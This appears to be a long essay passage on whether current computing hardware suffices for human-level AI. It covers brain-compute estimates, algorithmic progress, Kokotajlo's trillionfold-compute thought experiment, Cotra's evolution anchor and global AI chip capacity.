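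People who hold McCarthy's view now only need to defend a much weaker claim than he did, that today's chips are fast enough. A single good chip is about a billion times as fast as a PDP-10. People usually check whether chips are fast enough by comparing them with a brain.

### Counting the brain's signals

Moravec scaled up from the retina. Most later estimates count signals instead. A neuron fires by sending a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, to its synapses, the junctions where it meets other neurons. A spike that arrives at a synapse pushes the next neuron's voltage up or down by an amount that depends on the strength of that synapse, and a neuron whose voltage rises high enough fires in turn. The brain's computation is then roughly

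$$\text{synapses} \times \text{spikes per second at each} \times \text{FLOP per spike}.$$

The most thorough attempt to estimate these numbers is Carlsmith's 2020 report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than thirty experts. Most estimates of the number of synapses fall between $10^{14}$ and $10^{15}$. He uses a firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spike a second, well below the 100 that many older estimates assumed, mainly because the brain's energy supply is limited. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if neurons averaged even 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate gives $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ signals a second.

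The number of FLOP needed per signal is harder to settle. The simplest estimate is one, because the synapse adds a number to a voltage. But real synapses release their chemical messenger partly at random, and its effect rises and fades over some milliseconds. One engineer budgets 40 operations for that rise and fade alone. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per signal, so his range runs from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s. He thinks $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, and he puts less than a 10 percent chance on needing more than $10^{21}$.

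Physics sets a rough upper limit on how much the brain can compute. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature requires at least about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most about $7 \times 10^{21}$ bits a second. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive.

All these figures are estimates of what would be enough. Carlsmith compares making them to counting the bricks in the only bridge anyone has seen, which shows that this many bricks are enough but not whether fewer would do. The estimates also assume that the signals between cells carry the information that matters. In an earlier report, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating the brain's individual molecules would take $10^{43}$ FLOP/s, far beyond any computer. Some of Carlsmith's experts doubted his range, and he admits that the people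 he spoke to may have leaned towards low numbers.

### One gaming card

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on the safety of brain-like AI, gives a lower estimate. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) gives 75 percent odds that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed. By human level, he means able to do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. The estimate covers only running the AI, and it allows people about three years after discovering the algorithm to make it efficient.

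Byrnes assumes $10^{14}$ synapses and one FLOP per signal, which gives him at most $10^{14}$ FLOP/s. The card performs slightly less, $8.3 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP/s. He argues that the true requirement is much lower, because a program can carry out the brain's algorithm without imitating its neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly far faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them.

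In December 2025 Byrnes added a better example. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to imitate it perfectly struggled to reach full speed on a PC a thousand times faster, yet looser imitations had played the same games well enough on the 25-megahertz PCs of the 1990s. Byrnes guesses that copying neurons takes about 100 times more computation than necessary, though he admits he can't justify the number. His estimate of $10^{14}$ doesn't depend on it, because he hasn't subtracted any of this waste. The factor of 100 is therefore a margin for error, about large enough to cover Carlsmith's highest estimate of the computation each synapse needs.

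When Byrnes wrote, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first human-level systems to need about $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s five years after their debut. He suspects that many of them pictured a larger version of today's language models. At the other extreme, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has said he wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity could eventually fit general intelligence onto a home computer from 1995. Vision makes such claims harder to defend. By Moravec's figures, the eye delivers ten million pixels a second, and a PDP-10 was too slow to process each of them even once. So McCarthy was probably wrong about the computers of the 1970s if he meant a machine that sees and reacts at human speed, but he may have been right if he meant one that thinks slowly about a chess problem.

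### Why chips and brains are hard to compare

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and computer hardware, objected to using a graphics card's advertised speed, because a card reaches it only when multiplying large, full blocks of numbers. The brain's network is sparse, meaning that a neuron connects to few of the neurons around it. A card that treats such a network as a full block spends most of its time multiplying by zero. Cannell estimates that running a brain-sized network that way would take about $10^{17}$ FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's figure.

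Memory is an even tighter limit. The RTX 4090 can fetch about $10^{12}$ bytes a second from its memory, and it can do about eighty operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A company that serves many customers at once can keep the chip busy, because it fetches each parameter once and uses it for all of them. A single mind thinking one thought at a time uses each parameter once and then has to fetch the next. If every synaptic operation needs its own byte, $10^{14}$ operations a second would take a hundred cards. The brain avoids this problem by storing each synapse's strength at the synapse, where it is used. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synaptic strengths. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program recomputed the wiring at every step.

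Byrnes replied that the brain doesn't store very much information, despite its many synapses. He first estimated that an adult stores at most 10 gigabytes, which the card could read through a hundred times a second. After readers reminded him of Kim Peek, who is said to have memorised at least 9,000 books, he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes. That is about four times what the card's memory holds, though Byrnes thinks his estimate has enough margin to allow for the change. Cannell answered that storing information more compactly makes it slower to use. For example, a program can store a three-dimensional scene in a small neural network, but it then has to run the whole network to recover a single point, while a large table gives the answer almost at once.

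Cannell probably has the stronger argument, because Byrnes's figure for stored knowledge is weak evidence of how much working machinery a fast mind needs. But Cannell's objection raises Byrnes's hardware estimate by a factor of a hundred to a thousand, and the largest AI companies have hundreds of thousands of chips, each faster than a gaming card. The objection makes it doubtful that one gaming PC could run a human-level AI, but it only slightly weakens the claim that existing hardware suffices.

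Byrnes says that if he is badly wrong, the most likely reason is that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and make up for it with scale. Outside observers would then be unable to tell the shortage of ideas from a shortage of compute.

### A lifetime of learning

A mind also has to learn, so running compute is only part of the comparison. A person a little over thirty has lived for about $10^9$ seconds. With Carlsmith's figure of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, the total computation of that life is

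$$10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s} \times 10^{9}\ \text{s} = 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train Grok 4, a language model from July 2025. That is about 500 times the estimate for a human lifetime of brain computation, which ten thousand chips running constantly at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s each could perform in 28 hours. Even at the top of Carlsmith's range, a lifetime takes $10^{26}$ FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's training. The brain would have to need more than $5 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s for a lifetime to take more computation than training Grok 4 did.

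Cannell did the same calculation for language alone. He assumed the brain's language areas run at $10^{13}$ FLOP/s for $10^9$ seconds and got $10^{22}$ FLOP, about a thirtieth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The gap in the amount of text is larger, since a child of thirteen has heard perhaps a hundred million words and GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion word-pieces.

Byrnes also noticed that raising a newborn to be a competent engineer of twenty takes about twenty times the computation of a year of that engineer's work. For AI, the same ratio might be several hundred million, by an estimate he cites from Holden Karnofsky. Byrnes has no great explanation for the difference. The researcher Carl Shulman suggests that the brain is an enormous network that stops training very early. Chinchilla, the DeepMind model with the balanced recipe, was trained on twenty word-pieces of text for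 every parameter. If the brain's $10^{14}$ synapses were parameters, the same recipe would require $2 \times 10^{15}$ word-pieces, which would take a person about 19 million years at one every 0.3 seconds. Larger networks do learn more from each example, so if Shulman is right, people learn quickly partly because their brains are so big, which supports the view that more compute would help. Byrnes doubts that this explains most of the difference, because he thinks the cortex, the brain's outer layer, learns by rules too unlike a language model's for the same scaling laws to apply.

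If these estimates are even roughly right, today's hardware is enough for a machine that learns the way people do, though they don't show that anyone knows how to build one. The estimates also leave out the computation it would take to replicate evolution, which spent hundreds of millions of years producing the brain wiring a child starts with. Nor do they account for the time needed to gain experience, because a computer that can do thirty years of arithmetic in a day still can't fit thirty years of handling real objects into that day.

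### What is supposed to be missing

In his interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research, in which people tinkered and looked for interesting results, and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies liked the scaling recipe, which mixed compute, data and a network of a certain size, because it was a low-risk way to spend money, whereas research might not produce a discovery. Good text is now running short, and he concludes that the age of research has returned, "just with big computers".

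Sutskever thinks the most basic fault of current models is that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". He describes a programming assistant that fixes one bug and introduces a second, then fixes the second and brings back the first. He also compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. He and Patel agree that the second student will have the better career. Sutskever says today's models are like the first student, only more so, because companies design training exercises to resemble the tests they want their models to do well on.

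The comparison is striking, but he offers no measurement to support it. He also made it in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra's score on the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 suggests that the gap in handling novelty has narrowed since then. OpenAI did not start over with a new kind of learning to narrow it.

The BabyLM Challenge tests learning from little data more directly. Entrants train language models on no more text than a child hears, at most a hundred million words. Some winners have done better on tests of grammar and language understanding than models trained on trillions of words, so better methods can narrow the gap. Yet when the organisers analysed the 2024 entries, they found a strong relationship between compute and score, with models that used more training compute tending to do better even though the amount of text was limited. Learning efficiently from little data therefore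 seems to depend partly on compute, at least for language.

The other item on most lists is continual learning, the ability to keep learning while in use. A deployed language model can take notes and reread them. But if a company keeps training it on new material, each update changes parameters that older skills also depend on, and the model can lose those skills, a failure called catastrophic forgetting. Byrnes considers learning on the job essential for real AGI. He thinks people's advantage over AI is greater at tasks they have to figure out than at tasks they already know. In his June 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that language models won't reach AGI however far they scale, and that a fairly simple learning algorithm like the cortex's, still undiscovered, would reach it with modest hardware.

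*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), reports a fairly broad consensus that the current approach can't reach human-level AGI without changes. It lists continual learning, working memory and robust decision-making among the missing capabilities. Albanie, who proposed the Compute Theory of Everything, co-wrote the paper, as did Shane Legg.

Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind disagree with Byrnes about how far away the missing pieces are. They treat continual learning as an extension of today's methods that a very large research community is already pursuing, and they think current methods may develop fairly smoothly into AGI as people add to them. Byrnes expects a different kind of algorithm. Ideas are missing on both views, but if Genewein and colleagues are right, supplying them could take a few more years of ordinary engineering.

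### How much have ideas contributed?

If ideas matter as much as McCarthy thought, the compute needed to reach a given result should fall over time, and it has. OpenAI found that the compute needed to match AlexNet at recognising photographs fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7 times a year. Later studies of image recognition and of language models estimated a rate of about 3 times a year. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate of about 6 times a year from a 2025 study that compared models across many benchmarks. The highest estimates, 16 to 60 times a year, come from Aaron Scher's essay *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025).

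The studies measure different things. The language figure of 3 comes from the loss and mostly reflects improvements in the main training run. The figure of 6 comes from test scores, so it also includes gains from later training that makes a model better at reasoning or following instructions without making it a better predictor. Scher measures how quickly the least training compute needed to reach a given score has fallen. Developers who reach that score later have advantages, such as being able to train on answers written by a larger, older model whose own training compute isn't counted. His figure may accurately describe how fast an ability spreads to smaller developers, but it exaggerates how fast the leaders are improving their methods.

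Training compute for the largest models has grown about fourfold a year. If methods improve threefold a year, they account for

$$\frac{\log 3}{\log 3 + \log 4} \approx 44\%$$

of the growth in effective compute, and at sixfold for about 56 percent. So ideas and hardware have contributed about equally, which is bad news for anyone who credits the progress to only one of them. But these rates measure how cheaply people can reach results that somebody had already reached. An idea that made a machine learn continually for the first time would barely register in them.

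The division also assumes that a better method saves the same factor at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an earlier estimate that better methods had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed the main innovations of that period from small modern models and measured how much worse the models became. These innovations explained less than a factor of ten, and others in the published literature added less than another factor of ten. Together they explained less than a factor of 100, which left most of the 22,000 unaccounted for.

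They found much of the rest when they trained models at several sizes. The largest part came from the switch to the transformer, the layout of connections that nearly all language models now use, from an older design called the LSTM. As compute grows, a transformer's error falls along a steeper curve. Suppose the removable part of the loss falls as $C^{-\alpha}$ for the old design and $C^{-\beta}$ for the new one, where $C$ is training compute and $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$. To match a transformer trained with compute $C$, the old design needs compute proportional to $C^{\beta/\alpha}$, so the saving grows as

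$$C^{\beta/\alpha - 1}.$$

With invented values of 0.05 and 0.06, the saving grows as $C^{0.2}$, so a millionfold increase in compute makes the new design's advantage sixteen times larger. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from their experiments and could account for a factor of 6,930, most of it from the switch to the new design. Progress for small models has been far slower than the usual estimates imply.

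The result relies on extrapolation well beyond the model sizes the researchers trained. It also fits poorly with the statement in Genewein and colleagues that the gains came mostly from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. If the result holds up, it only partly supports each side of the debate over hardware and ideas, because developers in 2023 would have got much less from their computers without the transformer, introduced in 2017, which would itself have been much less useful on the computers of 2012.

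### Ideas need experiments

Believers in compute have a good reply to this. Even if ideas are what's missing, researchers need compute to run the experiments that show which ideas work. For example, they found the operations needed for McCarthy's single photograph only by running a large computational search.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in 5. One former employee of a leading laboratory guessed that $100,000 of computing resources might be worth a million dollars of researchers' salaries. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements, while academics more often said it would take conceptual breakthroughs.

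Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the interviews were about automating AI research, which isn't the same as general intelligence. Employees of the leading companies work where large computers produce results, and several academics described a culture that rewards scepticism, so the split may reflect workplaces as much as AI itself. The interviews are more useful on how research is done. Fifteen of the 25 participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them said the hard part is telling good ideas from bad. A doctoral student said that nobody can recognise a paradigm-shifting idea in advance. If so, researchers have to try many ideas, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of the best will look ordinary until somebody tries them at scale.

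Using AI programs as researchers wouldn't remove this limit. Genewein and colleagues mention an estimate that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. A company whose researchers were programs could have about 18 times as many within weeks by adding chips. But however fast the programs worked, they would still have to run increasingly large experiments and wait for the results.

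Byrnes also responds that far more people experiment on small computers than on giant ones, and he finds it plausible that a start-up or a university group will discover an algorithm with a much better scaling law and bring it to human level on whatever hardware it has. Two earlier advances give this some support. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two gaming cards, and the Google team that introduced the transformer trained its larger version on eight graphics cards in three and a half days. Both ideas beat their rivals at that size. But the transformer's full advantage appeared only after other people had used many thousands of times as much computing power on it, and nobody knows how many equally good ideas did worse than their rivals in their first small test. The brain gives some indication of how much hardware a finished human-level algorithm would need, but it can't be used to estimate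 how many failed experiments it would take to find one.

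## What today's methods might do with a trillion times more computing power

With a trillion times more computing power, researchers could keep experimenting through almost any number of failures. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, asked what they would build. ("OOM" is short for order of magnitude.) In his thought experiment, a fairy makes every computer on Earth a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and connections to match. Researchers then work for five years with the ideas they really had in that period. OpenAI used about $10^{23}$ FLOP to train GPT-3 in reality, but in this scenario it has $10^{35}$ available.

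He then asked how likely it was that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, would appear by the end of 2020. His answer was 90 percent, or 99 percent if he ignored other people's doubts. Transformative AI isn't quite the same as general intelligence, since a narrow system that designed weapons or medicines might qualify. Still, four of his five designs aim at something like a general mind, so his estimate comes close to answering the scale-up reading of the question.

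### Five ways to spend $10^{35}$ operations

OmegaStar is a hypothetical, enlarged version of AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that learned to play the strategy game StarCraft II at a professional level. AlphaStar had about $10^8$ parameters, a tenth of the number of synapses in a honeybee's brain, and took $10^{23}$ FLOP to train. Kokotajlo makes it ten million times larger, about the size of a human brain, and supposes that it could then learn a game using at most $10^{30}$ FLOP. The online shop Steam had 30,000 games, so learning them all would take $3 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP, about a third of the budget. The agent would also learn to predict text and video, and would chat with billions of people. Extra compute allows a bigger network and more practice, and the games supply the scores used in training. Kokotajlo has to assume that such a large game-playing agent would train properly, which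 some of the people he consulted doubted, and that it would acquire general skills rather than 30,000 separate sets of tricks.

Amp(GPT-7) starts with a language model of $10^{17}$ parameters that learns from $10^{17}$ pieces of text, video and audio. By the rule of six operations per parameter, training it takes $6 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP. Programmers then link many calls to the model into what he calls a bureaucracy. One call splits a task into parts, other calls do the parts, and another combines the results. The most elaborate bureaucracy would run continuously, write notes to itself and follow a goal stored in a text file. Finally he breeds them. He runs 50,000 bureaucracies for 100 million calls each, lets the best ones reproduce, and repeats this for 50,000 generations, which costs

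$$50{,}000 \times 50{,}000 \times 10^{8} \times 6 \times 10^{17} = 1.5 \times 10^{35}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

A commenter pointed out that running a model takes two operations per parameter, not six, but also that the estimate assumes only one word-piece per call. If each call uses a thousand, the breeding takes $5 \times 10^{37}$ FLOP, 500 times the budget. The plan also assumes somebody can score a bureaucracy for general competence.

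Crystal Nights, named after a short story, is for people who suspect that present networks lack some ingredient nobody has identified. Programmers build a virtual planet with fairly realistic physics and stock it with simple creatures whose genes determine their bodies and brains. Then they let the creatures breed, for a billion simulated years if necessary. Kokotajlo borrowed an estimate that repeating evolution would take about $10^{41}$ FLOP, a million times the budget he was assuming, so he looked for shortcuts. The programmers could start with large-brained land animals instead of worms, which he thought might save one or two orders of magnitude. They could also let big brains use no energy, and scatter monoliths around the landscape that dispense food when a creature solves a reasoning puzzle. This approach uses compute in place of the missing idea, but someone still has to design a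 world where evolution favors intelligence.

Neuromorph imitates the brain directly. Researchers would scan a brain, fill in the details the scanner missed with plausible guesses, and simulate a year of its activity to see whether it learned anything. Then they would adjust the guesses and try again, with 100,000 brains in each of 100,000 generations. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for how a neuron's voltage changes, takes 1.2 million FLOP to simulate one neuron for one second. A whole brain would therefore take about $10^{17}$ FLOP/s, and a simulated year up to $10^{25}$ FLOP. The method uses trial and error in place of knowledge of how brains are wired, but it assumes that researchers know which details to vary and can recognise a slight improvement in a brain that mostly produces gibberish.

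Skunkworks would evolve engineering designs in simulation, and is the only one of the five that isn't meant to be a mind. NASA engineers once used an evolutionary program to design antennas for a small spacecraft. The program varied a design, simulated it, kept the better versions and repeated. A pair of the resulting antennas reached 93 percent efficiency, against 38 percent for a pair designed by a contractor. Kokotajlo imagines doing this with rocket engines and much else, with a million times more computation in each simulation. The method only works where engineers understand the physics well enough to simulate it. A commenter from the aerospace industry replied that he is often short of measurements rather than computation, for example of how fuel sloshes in weightlessness, and Kokotajlo largely agreed.

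Of the five, Amp(GPT-7) relies most on data that people have already recorded. In the other four, programs generate most of the experience, so more compute also produces more data. But learning from that experience requires a way to score the results. Games and antenna design have one, but nobody has written one down for general intelligence.

### What evolution spent

The figure of $10^{41}$ comes from *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model using what was known in 2020, by comparing the task with several biological processes, including a single human lifetime. The largest was the whole history of animal brains. Sempere (2022) quotes her calculation at length in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*.

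Nearly all animals have neurons, so Cotra started the clock when animals split off from other complex life, about 600 million years or roughly $10^{16}$ seconds ago. For the typical animal she chose the nematode, a tiny worm. Between $10^{20}$ and $10^{22}$ of them are alive at any time, and she assumed that each one's nervous system performs 10,000 FLOP/s. The total is

$$10^{21}\ \text{animals} \times 10^{4}\ \text{FLOP/s} \times 10^{16}\ \text{s} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

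Counting larger brains hardly changes the result. Seven billion human brains at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s each total about $7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP/s, less than the worms' $10^{25}$, and there were no people for almost all of evolutionary history.

Training Grok 4 took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Evolution, on this estimate, used

$$\frac{10^{41}}{5 \times 10^{26}} = 2 \times 10^{14}$$

times as much, or 200 trillion such training runs. If the largest runs kept growing fourfold every year, they would reach that size in about 24 years. At the efficiency of today's chips, however, a run of that size would consume several hundred million years' worth of the world's present electricity.

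An older estimate counts neurons instead of animals. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, multiplied $10^{19}$ insects by 100,000 neurons each and added a factor of ten for everything else, which gave $10^{25}$ neurons. To squeeze a billion years of their activity into a one-year run, they calculated, a computer would need between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ FLOP/s. The range is so wide because nobody knows how much detail a simulated neuron needs. (Multiplying out their own assumptions gives a lower end nearer $10^{34}$, which makes about $3 \times 10^{41}$ FLOP over the year, close to Cotra's figure.)

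A human engineer could do better than natural selection, which isn't directed at intelligence and often acts on other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom thought this might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude of computing power and saw no good way to tell which. Crystal Nights needs a saving of six orders of magnitude, which is well within their range, but the range is too wide to be very reassuring.

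Both estimates leave out the animals' environment. A neuron's activity depends on what the animal encounters, so Sempere argues that a program that repeated evolution would have to simulate the environment too, just as DeepMind's AlphaGo needed a simulated Go board to train on. He doesn't know how much computation this would add. The game Minecraft needs about $5 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP/s, while a supercomputer for simulating the atmosphere performs $6 \times 10^{16}$. If one simulation served the whole planet, either figure would be negligible next to the $10^{25}$ FLOP/s for the brains. But if each worm needed its own simulation, with even a millionth of Minecraft's computing power, the environments would take fifty times as much computing power as the brains.

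Shulman and Bostrom expected a simpler artificial environment, designed to reward abstract reasoning, to work better than a close copy of nature. That may be right for a machine that proves theorems, but it's less convincing for a creature that has to find food and avoid injury, because most of its task is dealing with its surroundings. Using robots in the real world would avoid the need to simulate physics, but the robots couldn't be sped up as a simulation can, and the experiment might take millions of years.

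### Whether Earth was lucky

Anyone who uses evolution as a yardstick also assumes that it would produce human-level intelligence a second time. Its success on Earth is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Suppose that human-level intelligence evolves on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life. The intelligent inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if such intelligence evolved on nearly every planet with life. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. If Earth was that lucky, a program that repeated its history once would almost certainly fail to produce human-level intelligence.

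Philosophers disagree about how to reason here. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should think of themselves as a random sample of all observers. Every observer comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so the fact that it evolved on ours can't by itself show whether evolving it was easy. The self-indication assumption adds that a person's own existence favours theories with more observers. Easy evolution would produce $10^{1000}$ times as many observers as hard evolution, so the assumption raises its relative odds by the same factor, and hardly any evidence from biology could outweigh that. Many people will feel that this proves too much. The same assumption also makes it certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, as long as one gives that any chance at all to begin with.

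Without the self-indication assumption, the details of evolutionary history matter. The selection effect guarantees that intelligence evolved among our own ancestors, but not that it evolved in other animals. Moravec can therefore still cite octopuses and crows as evidence, and getting from a primitive nervous system to a crow probably didn't take extraordinary luck. But these animals and humans inherited neurons from a common ancestor, so the evolution of neurons could have been a fluke, and so could the last step from something like a crow to a human.

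Timing provides another clue. Suppose that evolution had to pass $n$ hard steps in order, each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of finishing them all within a time $t$ is then roughly proportional to $t^n$. Humans appeared after about 4.4 billion of the 5.5 billion years for which Earth can support life. So among planets where intelligence evolves at all, the fraction where it evolves as early as it did here is

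$$\left(\frac{4.4}{5.5}\right)^{n},$$

which is 21 percent for seven steps and about one in five billion for a hundred. A long series of lucky accidents is therefore very unlikely. By similar reasoning, at most one hard step probably occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines separated.

The formula limits the number of hard steps but not their difficulty, so the odds against a single step could still have been a trillion to one. This matters less if the step was something like the origin of life, which engineers don't have to repeat. Still, $10^{41}$ FLOP isn't a safe upper limit on what Crystal Nights would need, even with the environment included. Cotra gave evolution only a tenth of the weight in her forecast.

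### From computing power to ability

One reviewer liked the thought experiment's question much better than its answers. In the reviewer's view, the five designs describe what goes into the computer but leave readers to imagine impressive results. Skunkworks, for example, amounts to the claim that more compute would help with engineering simulations. The reviewer also questioned the large numbers in Amp(GPT-7). The compute used to train GPT-3 would have been enough to breed bureaucracies of GPT-3 for 1,600 generations, so there should be a reason why 50,000 generations would be enough if 1,600 are not.

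This is a serious objection, and Kokotajlo mostly conceded it. He replied that he had wanted people to argue over a specific number and had felt uneasy about publishing detailed plans for AGI.

For language models, scaling laws partly predict what more computing power would do. By DeepMind's 2022 formula, GPT-3's loss is about 0.31 above the lowest possible, given its size and amount of training text. A model with $10^{17}$ parameters, trained on $10^{17}$ word-pieces, would be only about 0.008 above it. A trillion times more computing power would therefore achieve nearly all the possible improvement in text prediction. Whether such a predictor would be generally intelligent depends on whether Gwern's scaling hypothesis is true.

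But people haven't written $10^{17}$ word-pieces. Suppose the usable public text comes to 300 trillion, roughly what Epoch AI estimated in 2024. The same enormous model would then stay about 0.037 above the lowest loss. Training it would take about $2 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP, less than one percent of the budget, and adding parameters would lower the loss by less than 0.001. The remaining computing power would be useless for this purpose unless video, sound or text written by models could make up for the missing text. These estimates also apply the formula to models almost seven orders of magnitude larger than the largest ones DeepMind used to fit it.

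Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, tested Neuromorph by shrinking it. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Simulating 100 worms for a day each, over 100 generations, would take

$$302 \times 1.2 \times 10^{6} \times 86{,}400 \times 100 \times 100 \approx 3 \times 10^{17}\ \text{FLOP},$$

or about three dollars' worth of computing. If the method works for people, he asked, why hadn't anyone done it for worms? Kokotajlo suggested that worms are harder per neuron, because their genes can specify each one individually, and admitted that he hadn't looked into the research. He considered Neuromorph the least promising of his designs but still more likely than not to succeed.

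Shah also worried, more broadly, that such plans leave many details open, such as how a simulated brain receives its inputs, and that some of these will prove very difficult, though nobody can tell which without trying. Kokotajlo answered that neural networks tend to work even when their designers get details wrong. The success of language models supports him where training can follow a clear error signal. Shah's worry seems better founded for Neuromorph and Crystal Nights, where most early candidates would fail completely and give the search little guidance.

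Kokotajlo later reduced his estimate to 80 percent and listed the ways in which twelve orders might not be enough.

- Scaling laws might break down. He gave this a 20 percent chance within the next six orders, but thought that some of the other designs would probably work anyway, so it cost him only about 5 points.
- Long tasks might need long training. If a system has to work for months before anyone can score the result, each lesson costs months of running compute, and even $10^{35}$ FLOP buys too few lessons. He took off 10 points for this.
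- Something unforeseen might go wrong, and he took off 5 more. He counted a shortage of data here, along with the possibility that intelligence needs some special structure which even Crystal Nights wouldn't find.

Some people told him that hard problems usually look easier than they are, so he should lower his estimate to 50 percent. He replied that the wish to seem respectable biases people at least as strongly in the other direction. He gave only a little weight to the more cautious forecasts of academics and economists.

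His 5 points for scaling laws look too low. He treats the designs' chances of success as nearly independent. But if prediction and practice fail at such a scale, that is reason to suspect the problem is harder than anyone thought, and blind search would then probably struggle too. He also treats a shortage of data as a minor item, although it would leave most of the compute in Amp(GPT-7) idle.

Other people who had studied the question were less confident. Kokotajlo read Cotra's charts as giving about even odds that $10^{35}$ FLOP would be enough. Carlsmith, who made the brain estimates, put the chance of AI that can plan and understands its own situation at 25 percent with a million times more computing power and 65 percent with a trillion times more. The gap between 50 and 90 percent comes mostly from different intuitions about how hard the problem is.

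### The first three orders

Some of the twelve orders have since become real. GPT-3 took $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train, and

$$\log_{10}\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{3.14 \times 10^{23}} \approx 3.2,$$

so Grok 4 was 3.2 orders of magnitude larger. Newer models may have used several times more, which adds less than one further order. Kokotajlo wrote in reply to the reviewer that he could have made much the same case with six extra orders, but not with three.

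Those three orders of magnitude improved language models more than his readers had reason to expect. In a note to the post, Lukas Finnveden extrapolated that it would take about $10^{27}$ FLOP to match paid online workers on the tests most similar to predicting the next word. The post's own forecast was near-perfect results on the tests in the GPT-3 paper after four more orders of magnitude in both model size and training time, or about $10^{31}$ FLOP. Models trained with less than $10^{27}$ FLOP now score near the maximum on most of those tests and are being tested on olympiad mathematics instead. With about a hundred-millionth of the training compute the post assumed for Amp(GPT-7), language models already do much of what it was supposed to do, including dividing up tasks, searching the web, writing and running programs, and leaving themselves notes.

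Progress came through language and methods that GPT-3 didn't have, and no laboratory got there by evolving creatures on a virtual planet or training one agent on every game in a shop. Developers now train models to follow instructions, apply reinforcement learning to problems with checkable answers, and let models reason at length before they reply. If such improvements reduced the compute needed by a factor of three to six each year, five years of them added another 2.4 to 3.9 orders of magnitude. The total gain in effective compute is then 5.6 to 7.1 orders of magnitude, about half of the twelve in a trillionfold increase.

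However, the thought experiment held the methods of 2020 fixed. A version of GPT-3 with 1,600 times the training compute and no other changes would probably have predicted text much better but still followed instructions unreliably. Progress since 2020 therefore doesn't show how far compute alone would have gone.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says Cotra's report got the scaling hypothesis right, but that its main forecast, AGI around the 2050s, is no longer plausible. It places most current forecasts between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Forecasters who give much later dates generally expect the present approach to fail.

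### All the world's chips

On the existing-chips reading, the hardware is already in data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world's AI chips have the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip that performs about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), that total was for January 2026, and the chips drew over 10 gigawatts, about twice as much power as New York City. By November, Epoch AI's *AI chips* put capacity growth at 2.6-fold in a year. The total may therefore now be near 40 million H100-equivalents, or $4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP/s.

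Training runs typically get less than half of a chip's advertised speed. At 40 percent, a year on every AI chip in the world would yield

$$0.4 \times 4 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP/s} \times 3.15 \times 10^{7}\ \text{s} \approx 5 \times 10^{29}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

This is a thousand times the compute used to train Grok 4 and 6.2 orders of magnitude more than was used for GPT-3. At that rate, reaching $10^{35}$ FLOP would take 200,000 years, and reaching Cotra's figure for evolution would take 200 billion years, more than ten times the age of the universe.

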